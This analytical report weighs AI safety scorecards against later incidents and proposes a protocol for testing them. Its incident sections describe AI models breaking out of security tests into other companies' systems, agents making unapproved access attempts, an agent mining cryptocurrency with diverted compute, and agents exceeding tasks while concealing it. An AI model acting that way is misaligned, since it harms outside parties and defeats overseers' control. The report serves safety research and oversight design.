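Letter grades exaggerate small differences. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C in the results table, although the text gives the grade as C+. In the winter edition it scored 2.31 and got a C+. One new expert joined the panel between the two editions, which could easily explain a change of 0.03.

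The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that it has little evidence on practices that companies rarely disclose, such as how they secure model weights, and that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documents. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

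Mistral, which came last, objected that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets anyone download and modify its models. One indicator counts this against a developer because users can strip out the safeguards, while another counts it in the developer's favour because users can run the model privately. Both effects are real, so the objection is partly about which should matter more, a judgement the index leaves to the experts.

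### Weights that nobody chose

Averaging the domains gives the indicators unequal weight. Suppose an expert counts every indicator in a domain equally. Each domain is worth a sixth of the total, so the share of one indicator is 1/6 divided by the number of indicators in its domain:

| Domain | Indicators | Share of the total for each |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% |
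| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

An indicator in one of the smallest domains counts 2.5 times as much as one in the largest, and twelve of the 37 indicators make up half of the total weight. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so that topic accounts for 12.5% of the total, while testing for dangerous capabilities accounts for 2.8%. Adding an indicator also lowers the weight of the other indicators in its domain. When the Summer 2026 edition added two to Current Harms, the share of each of the other seven fell from 2.4% to 1.9%.

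Some of this may be sensible. Each of the four Safety Frameworks indicators corresponds to one of SaferAI's four dimensions, so each covers what Stelling and colleagues split into about 16 criteria. An indicator that broad should probably count for more than whether a company signed a particular pledge.

If every indicator is worth the same number of points, commitments with more indicators carry more weight. In the White House study, the commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while the commitment on letting outsiders report flaws has two and makes up 7%. Public reporting therefore counts more than three times as much, although the White House never said it was that much more important.

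The hidden weights probably have little effect on the broad ranking. By the earlier formula for weighted totals, totals using the index's weights would correlate with equally weighted totals at about 0.93 if the 37 indicators were uncorrelated, and above 0.99 if they correlated at 0.3. Companies that do well in one domain also tend to do well in others, and the same three companies lead all six domains. The weights matter more for companies with similar scores, such as Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

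### Incidents inside the score

One of the indicators added in 2026, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", covers past harm involving a company's AI products and how the company responded. It is useful to someone who wants to know how a company has behaved, but using it for validation repeats the error of counting the outcome as a checklist item.

The indicator would also be hard to use as an outcome by itself. Compared with the earlier definition of a fatal accident, it leaves a lot open:

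| Part of the definition | How the index handles it |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Ranges from alleged wrongful deaths to stolen source code |
| Severity | "Serious potential or actual harm" |
| Unit | The company's AI products, though Google DeepMind's entry includes lawsuits over chatbots made by a separate company, Character.AI |
| Time window | Everything up to 3 June 2026, with no start date |
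| Exposure | No adjustment for the number of users |
| Detection | News reports, lawsuits, outside researchers and companies' own disclosures |

The entries differ widely. The xAI entry describes the mass production of sexualised images, including images of children. The Mistral entry describes hackers stealing 450 repositories of the company's code and data. Much of the OpenAI entry consists of lawsuits and criminal cases whose allegations remain in dispute. The Alibaba Cloud entry concerns an AI agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. That incident became public because the researchers described it in a paper, so a less open company might have had the same incident without receiving an entry.

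The company's response is a practice, unlike the harm itself, so a scorecard could reasonably include it. The index combines the two, and its experts grade whole domains, so outsiders can't remove the incidents alone, only the entire Current Harms domain. Without that domain, xAI, which came seventh, would be about level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which came fifth and sixth. xAI's overall score of 0.65 is equivalent to 3.9 points over six domains. Its F in Current Harms contributes less than 0.7 of those points, so its average over the other five domains is between 0.64 and 0.78. Z.ai's would be between 0.66 and 0.72.

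Even that wouldn't rule out outcome leakage, because the experts received the evidence for all six domains together. In comments on risk assessment, one expert complained that companies' definitions of danger were out of touch with real risks, "including death".

### How far the rankings agree

Google and Google DeepMind count as one company in this table. A dash means that the study didn't cover the company.

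| Company | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |

Across the eight companies in the first two columns, the rank correlation is 0.86, much higher than the 0.37 between two ratings of US hospitals. The second and third columns share five companies and differ only in the order of Google and Meta. AI Lab Watch, a weighted scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, also put Google DeepMind (20%) well above Meta (5%). It seems to have been abandoned, since the Future of Life Institute says it was last updated in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different order of Google and Meta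 to their focus on frameworks. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while other scorecards also count things like safety research.

This agreement is some evidence that the scorecards measure the same thing, but that thing could be how thoroughly a company documents its work. Stelling and colleagues restricted their study to frameworks partly because companies that publish more could otherwise look better. The scorecards also share sources. The index takes its Safety Frameworks indicators and some of the evidence behind them from SaferAI, and uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. The correlation of 0.86 comes from two studies with separate rubrics, though both rely on what companies wrote about themselves.

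### Accountability and pressure to improve

A scorecard can be useful even if it predicts nothing. Stelling and colleagues argue that comparing companies shows which commitments are feasible. If one developer appoints an executive responsible for risk, the others can't easily claim that this is infeasible. The detailed scores also show each company what to fix and help regulators and investors see what each company has promised.

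Scoring companies repeatedly shows when they weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the framework said only that xAI "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, and xAI's scores fell on three criteria as a result. Such wording can have legal consequences. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a company is less likely to violate a framework that says only what it "may" do.

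When Wang and colleagues tried to score AI companies' promises to the White House, they found that many were too vague to check. They recommend that governments ask for precise commitments with public evidence. They also cite research finding that an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights gave social movements clear and newsworthy material for their campaigns.

Public pressure can distort the scores too. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. People could still use a score raised this way to help hold a company to its commitments, but it would be a less reliable indicator of the company's risk.

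None of the three scorecards was designed to forecast incidents. Stelling and colleagues come closest to a prediction when they say that bringing the median company up to the 54% its peers have shown to be possible could make AI substantially safer. They acknowledge that this depends on better frameworks being associated with lower risk, which their study assumes but doesn't test.

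## Testing a scorecard of AI developers against incidents

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken out of security tests, and in some cases into other organisations' computers. A ranking of developers already existed by then. The obvious comparison between the ranking and the disclosures gives a striking result, but nearly every problem described so far affects it.

### A ranking that points the wrong way

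The Future of Life Institute released the winter edition of its index on 2 December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), so the experts' grades can't reflect anything that happened in 2026. A test of the grades could use as its outcome a later, disclosed case in which a company's model entered an outside computer system without authorisation.

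Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents within six months. The incidents happened in security tests overseen by the same contractor, the Israeli company Irregular. OpenAI also had an incident in a test of its own. *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

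| Rank in December 2025 | Company | Score | Incident reported by Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.67 | Yes |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.31 | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Yes |
| 4 | xAI | 1.17 | |
| 5 | Z.ai | 1.12 | |
| 6 | Meta | 1.10 | Yes |
| 7 | DeepSeek | 1.02 | |
| 8 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | |

Suppose only these four companies had the incident. Pairing each of them with each of the other four gives 16 pairs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank above all four others, which makes 12 pairs, and Meta ranks above DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which adds two more. The higher-ranked company therefore had the incident in 14 of the 16 pairs, and the AUC is 2/16, or about 0.13. If the ranking had nothing to do with incidents, the probability of a result at least this far in the wrong direction would be 5.7%, because 4 of the 70 ways to pick four companies from eight produce one.

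This has the form of a prospective validation, because the scores came first. But nobody fixed the outcome in advance, and the result depends on the definition. Bloomberg says that the models hacked into external systems in "some cases", so some of the four companies may not qualify. Other incidents are borderline:

- Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes two xAI agents that made 31 unapproved attempts to reach a company's email and other services. The company's controls blocked all 31.
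- Alibaba Cloud's cryptocurrency-mining agent used computing power without authorisation, but did not obviously break into another organisation's computers.
- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, lists an OpenAI agent that reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server. OpenAI was both the developer and the victim.

| Companies counted as having the outcome | Pairs in which the higher-ranked company had it | AUC |
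|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | 14 of 16 | 0.13 |
| Only Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| The four and xAI, if blocked attempts count | 14 of 15 | 0.07 |
| The four and Alibaba Cloud, if its mining agent counts | 10 of 15 | 0.33 |

All four versions give results in the same direction, and all assume that the remaining companies had no such incident. A serious test would have to check that assumption by searching equally hard for every company, including in Chinese-language sources.

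### Why the ranking doesn't show that good practices cause incidents

The companies at the top of the index differ from the others in ways that could produce this result even if their safety practices help.

One factor is how capable a developer's models are. A model that can't break into a computer system won't do so, however carelessly its developer tests it. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's Mythos system with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. If the highest-ranked companies also have the models that are best at hacking, they face a hazard that the others don't yet face.

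They may also run more tests. Suppose every security test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, whichever company runs it. A company that runs 2,000 tests has an 86% chance of at least one incident, and a company that runs 100 has a 10% chance. The index makes this problem worse because its risk assessment domain rewards companies for testing dangerous capabilities and for letting outsiders test models before release. A company that skipped these tests would lose points but have no chance of an incident during them.

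Disclosure could have a similar effect, since greater openness could raise both a company's score and its incident count. An incident counts only if somebody reveals it. Cumming attributes the gap in scores between the top three companies and the rest partly to the others' limited disclosure, and one of the index's indicators covers the reporting of serious incidents.

However, an independent measure of openness only partly supports this explanation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they publish about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford University (2025) reports that xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are all in the bottom half, which fits the disclosure explanation. But Meta is too, and of the six companies scored every year, Meta now ranks last and OpenAI second to last. A company that is secretive about how it builds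 models might still disclose a break-in, especially if the victim is likely to notice.

The shared contractor is perhaps the biggest problem. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told an audience that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended because of an error. If he is right, one company's mistake produced incidents at four developers, and those incidents are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If Irregular also had no other clients among the eight companies, we would learn little from the outcome except which companies had hired Irregular. Lahav has released few technical details, so outsiders can't yet tell whether there was one error or several.

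Excluding Irregular's tests would still leave OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. If there were no other incidents, the test would have only one failure case, OpenAI, which ranks second on the scorecard. A company picked at random would rank first or second 25% of the time.

None of this clears the developers. Checking a contractor's work is a safety practice too, and a developer that hands a capable model to a contractor still has to know whether the test is isolated. The following data would help separate the explanations:

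| Explanation | Data needed | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Each model's results on the same hacking tests | Companies with equally capable models have similar incident rates |
| More testing | Number and length of test runs, and whether the internet was reachable | The gap disappears when incidents are divided by test runs |
| More disclosure | Logs inspected by outsiders, and reports from victims | Low-ranked companies have more undisclosed incidents |
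| Shared contractor | Every contractor's clients and number of tests | Other clients had incidents too, and non-clients had few |
| Worse practices at high-ranked companies | All of the above | A gap remains after accounting for the rest |

Even with all these data, a regression on eight companies couldn't separate the effects of the different variables. By the earlier formula for unrelated items, four variables that had nothing to do with incidents would explain 4/7, or 57%, of the variation on average. Records of individual tests would be much more informative, because a researcher could compare similar tests of similar models at different companies.

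### What counts as an incident in law

A legal definition of an AI incident could stop researchers from choosing an outcome measure to suit their conclusion. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused or could have caused harm. By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI.

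California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by the harm they cause. New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law.

| Law | What developers must report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls | In force since January 2026 |
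| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028; a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 |

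The outcome used in the worked example doesn't come from any of these laws. Under SB 53, a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would usually fall outside the categories that require an injury. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The deception category excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and a model can enter an outside system without deceiving its developer.

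The EU's wording is the better basis for a common outcome for severe incidents, because one death is enough to qualify. But it also covers incidents that lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", and people who agree on the facts of a suicide could disagree about whether a chatbot indirectly led to it. A researcher would need a rule for deciding such cases, and raters who don't know how the company scored.

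Access to the reports matters as much as the definition. California will anonymise and aggregate the incident data it publishes, so readers can see how many incidents there were but not whether low-scoring companies had more of them. SB 53 covers only developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, so some low-ranked companies may not have to report.

Public databases name companies, but they depend on what becomes public. Wei and Heim say that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The OECD's monitor draws its list of about 19,000 incidents and hazards from news reports, so companies that journalists write about more will tend to have higher counts.

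### Borrowing cases from other industries

AI incidents are few and interrelated, so a researcher might test an AI scorecard on older industrial disasters such as Texas City. This makes sense only for practices that would work in roughly the same way in both settings.

| Practice from the chemical-plant example | Would it carry over to AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the project can stop it | Probably, because schedule pressure affects both |
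| A second engineer approves changes | Probably; a second person could check a test's isolation before it starts |
| Contractors get the same safety training | Probably, if it includes the developer's rules for testing |
| The company investigates near misses | Probably, if it keeps logs of what its models do |
| Numerical limits for shutting down | Only partly, because AI has no agreed equivalent of a safe pressure |
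| An annual outside audit | Only partly, because models can change many times in a year |

The incidents in Irregular's tests make the second and third rows more plausible. Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, which are familiar causes to investigators of industrial accidents. This is a reason to include an item in the scorecard, but it doesn't show that the item predicts incidents.

The table also can't capture a difference between an AI agent and hot liquid held back by a closed valve, which is that the agent may try one route after another to complete its task. A control that works against equipment failure could therefore be too weak for an AI system, even if the organisation maintains it just as carefully.

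*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to use older cases. The benchmark tests how well AI models predict what happens to AI policies and whom they affect, so it isn't a test of scorecards. An appendix describes an earlier system that drew on 57 cases, 30 of them historical examples from areas including nuclear power, aviation, finance and public health. For each historical case, the researchers recorded a limit of the analogy to AI.

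Le and colleagues described every case as a causal chain with five links: a gap in policy, a failed control, a harmful result, the type of failure and its weakest point. A sceptical judge then tried to refute each link. None of the 57 chains survived at first, but 27 did once the researchers spelled out the evidence for each link. They explain that this shows the links can be defended once someone has argued for them, which is weaker evidence than a blind rater finding them independently.

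They also compared their labels for 11 governance failures with the official inquiries and found that 8 matched. That is far better than guessing among seven types of failure, but the 95% interval for the match rate runs from 39% to 94%. The check covers only failures, so it suggests that researchers can often classify why something failed, but not that they could have predicted which organisation would fail.

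More worryingly for anyone who wants an AI model to score old cases blind, choosing one with an early cut-off date may not prevent outcome leakage, though in theory it should. In the benchmark, Le and colleagues asked models about six facts from 2023 or later. One model whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021 got four right. Another got only one right, but could still reproduce many events from after its cut-off.

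Cases borrowed from other industries are most useful for testing a short list of organisational items, each with a written reason to expect it to work the same way at AI developers. A positive result would support those items in the industries the cases came from, but the full scorecard would still need a test on AI developers.

### A protocol for a fairer test

A research group could set up such a test now:

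1. Choose the companies and freeze their scores, with the evidence and the date for each item.
2. Have someone other than the company check the evidence.
3. Define a separate outcome for each level of severity.
4. Collect exposure data from every company in the same form.
5. Put incidents with a common cause in one group.
6. Publish the analysis plan before the outcome window opens.

Freezing the scores matters because rankings change quickly. In the summer 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. With that ranking, the four companies in Bloomberg's report would hold the top four of nine places, and so rank above the other five in all 20 pairs. But that edition also grades companies on past incidents, so the winter edition is the better one to freeze.

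The evidence should come from inside the company where possible, since a scorecard based on publications may mostly measure willingness to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the most advanced developers. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and could read confidential records and interview staff.

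The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and has them take less on trust. The fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but according to the paper, neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A test of a scorecard should record the level at which each company was audited. A company audited at level 2 might lose points that it would have kept at level 1, just because the auditors could see more.

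Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. This would address concerns that developers will pay for lenient audits. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and may benefit from the idea. The stronger reason for caution is that audits provide evidence for a score but don't prove that it predicts anything, as the mixed record of workplace audits shows.

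The paper recommends a new review after a serious incident, which is sensible for safety, but the new results must not replace the frozen score.

For the outcomes, a researcher might use four levels. The dollar threshold is invented.

| Level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | A model tries to act outside its authorisation, and a control stops it |
| 2 | A model enters a system that belongs to someone other than the developer or its contractors, without authorisation |
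| 3 | Such an entry destroys data, interrupts a service or costs the owner over $100,000 |
| 4 | A model's actions lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health |

Each level needs its own analysis, because a scorecard could predict blocked attempts well but deaths badly. An event belongs in the highest level it reaches. The blocked requests from xAI's agents would be level 1, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would be at least level 2.

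These levels depend on harm and access, but the agent's behaviour may matter too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal this. The list includes 25 incidents in which the agent did both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. A researcher could record these ratings alongside the severity level, because a harmless incident with active concealment might be a better warning of a disaster than an expensive accident.

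Exposure should at least include the number of test runs, their length, the model's hacking ability and whether it could reach the internet. Two companies that run the same number of tests can have very different exposure if only one gives its models internet access. Such access may soon vary more between companies. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute have argued that the best way to test some models may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments.

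Grouping incidents by cause prevents one error from dominating the result. The 31 blocked requests in Cybernews's report came from a single background feature, so they should count as one event. The researcher could also count all the incidents from the contractor Irregular's tests as one group, then repeat the analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, it depends mainly on those incidents.

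The analysis plan should also specify a simple baseline to compare with the scorecard. Le and colleagues found that a statistical baseline that used only a bill's jurisdiction predicted whether the bill would pass with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.86, while an AI model that read the bill scored 0.80. Similarly, model capability and the number of tests might together predict incidents better than any list of safety practices. A scorecard is worth using for prediction only if adding it to those two measures improves the predictions.

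Le and colleagues have also stored 68 dated predictions about pending bills, to check after the US Congress adjourns in January 2027. A scorecard's publisher could likewise store a dated forecast of which companies will have more incidents per test, and check it later.

### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose a researcher splits the companies into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group with the same exposure, and the low-scoring group's true incident rate is twice as high. To detect this difference, the researcher compares the number of incidents in each group. If the counts are a and b, the logarithm of their ratio has a variance of roughly 1/a + 1/b, which is about 4/D when D incidents are split about evenly between the groups.

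For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true log ratio has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. So

ln 2 = 2.8 × √(4/D), which gives D = 4 × 2.8² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65.

The researcher therefore needs about 65 independent events. A smaller difference takes many more:

| Incident rate in the low-scoring group, compared with the high-scoring group | Independent events needed |
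|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 190 |
| 2 times | About 65 |
| 3 times | About 26 |

If incidents typically came in groups of four that shared a cause, the researcher would need 260 incidents to get 65 independent events. Unequal exposure raises the number of independent events needed. If the high-scoring companies carried out 90% of the tests, that number would be about 110, because the other companies would produce few incidents even at twice the rate.

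Collecting 65 independent events would take six and a half years at a rate of ten a year. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, so it would have scored the companies about 13 times by then, and the frozen scores might describe practices that no longer existed. The researcher could finish sooner by studying level 1 events, but would then have to show that they predict the more serious ones.

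More incidents don't solve the problem of having only eight companies. Even if the researcher knew every company's incident rate exactly, the four low-scoring companies would all have higher rates than the four high-scoring ones by chance 1 time in 70. If one low-scoring company instead ranked just below one high-scoring company, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance would be 2 in 70. Practices could still be confounded with capability or country, however many incidents each company had.

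A better design would follow changes within companies. If a developer starts requiring a second person to check every test's isolation, a researcher can compare its rate of escapes per test before and after the change, and compare that difference with the trend at other developers over the same months. This controls for stable differences between companies. However, the developer may have added the rule because of an incident, and the rate would probably fall after an unusually bad month anyway. Ideally, the developer would introduce the check to its testing teams in a random order.

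### What people can use in the meantime

Regulators shouldn't use the current rankings to decide whom to inspect first. An agency that started at the bottom of the December 2025 index would have inspected Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek before any company in Bloomberg's report. For this kind of incident, it would do better to start with companies that run many tests on models with strong hacking abilities, and with contractors that work for several of these companies.

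They can also collect the missing data, for example through a short standard form on which every developer reports how many tests it ran, how many had internet access, which contractors it used and how many times a model exceeded its authorisation. Developers are unlikely to be frank if their answers lead to fines. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment well. In American aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the regulator. People are more willing to report to NASA because it has no power over airlines and can keep them anonymous. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses, while a regulator separately handled mandatory reports of serious harm.

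Auditors can report on individual practices before anyone validates a total score. They could watch someone try to reach the internet from inside a supposedly isolated test, check that the developer applies the same isolation rule to contractors, and check whether staff or software review what agents do. METR says that no agent on its list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if developers had applied it. This supports treating monitoring as an important item, although METR's list can only include incidents that somebody found.

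Developers don't need proof that a scorecard works before they fix a known weakness. A second check of a test's isolation is a small burden compared with a break-in at another company. Developers should record how often the check finds a fault, including faults that would not have led to an incident, because researchers will need those cases for comparison.
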